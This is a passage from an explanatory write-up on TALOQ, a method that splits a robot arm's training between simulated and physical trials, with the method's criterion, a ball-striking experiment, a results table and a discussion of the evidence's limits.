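If a policy has no earlier trials, θ has a single setting and there is no noise, γ is the square of the correlation between simulated and physical returns. With a lengthscale of 3, the correlation is 0.89 and γ is 0.80, so a search with k = 0.5 would simulate. With a lengthscale of 1, γ is 0.14 and the search would use the machine. After one simulated trial, repeating it would add no information, so γ would fall to zero. TALOQ therefore tends to explore new policies in simulation and refine promising ones on the machine.

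The engineer must be able to set θ on the physical machine during training. This is easy for a broken joint, which the engineer can imitate by switching off a motor, but harder for an icy floor.

Paul and colleagues tested TALOQ on a robot arm that had to hit a ball hanging from a rope and send it off at 0.75 m/s. The reward was 100 for exactly this speed and fell steeply on either side, with a small penalty for the arm's distance from the ball. The policy's five parameters were four joint angles and the frequency of the swing. There was a 5% chance that the third joint was stuck.

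The first experiments used two simulators, one of which stood in for reality. The other replaced the rope with a rigid pendulum and the 60 g ball with one weighing 1 kg. Policies trained only in this poor simulator didn't transfer at all. Running ALOQ only on the stand-in worked, but it needed more trials there than TALOQ did. TALOQ's results changed little over a wide range of k.

On the real arm, policies that ALOQ trained with 200 simulated trials had a median return of 4.23 over 20 repetitions. TALOQ had the same total budget but could split it between simulated and physical trials. The table gives the expected return of its best policy in each of three runs.

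| Physical trials used | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.19 | −6.07 | −4.98 |
| Up to 10 | 7.99 | −6.07 | 35.85 |
| Up to 20 | 28.18 | −6.07 | 35.85 |
| Up to 35 | 28.18 | 89.18 | 56.40 |
| Up to 50 | 28.18 | 89.18 | 93.60 |

The three runs needed 13, 34 and 48 physical trials to find policies with final returns of 28.18, 89.18 and 93.60, respectively. All three returns are far better than the simulation-only median, so the physical trials clearly helped. Three runs are too few to predict how many trials another task would need, and the second run made no progress in its first 20 trials. Paul and colleagues didn't run ALOQ on the real arm alone, so the only evidence that their method needs fewer physical trials than that approach comes from the simulated rehearsal. They also didn't test whether using the same physical trials to correct the simulator would have worked as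 well.

The final returns don't show whether the policies worked when the joint was stuck. A policy that struck perfectly with a healthy arm and missed completely with a damaged one would still average about 95. Separate returns for the healthy and damaged arm would have shown this.
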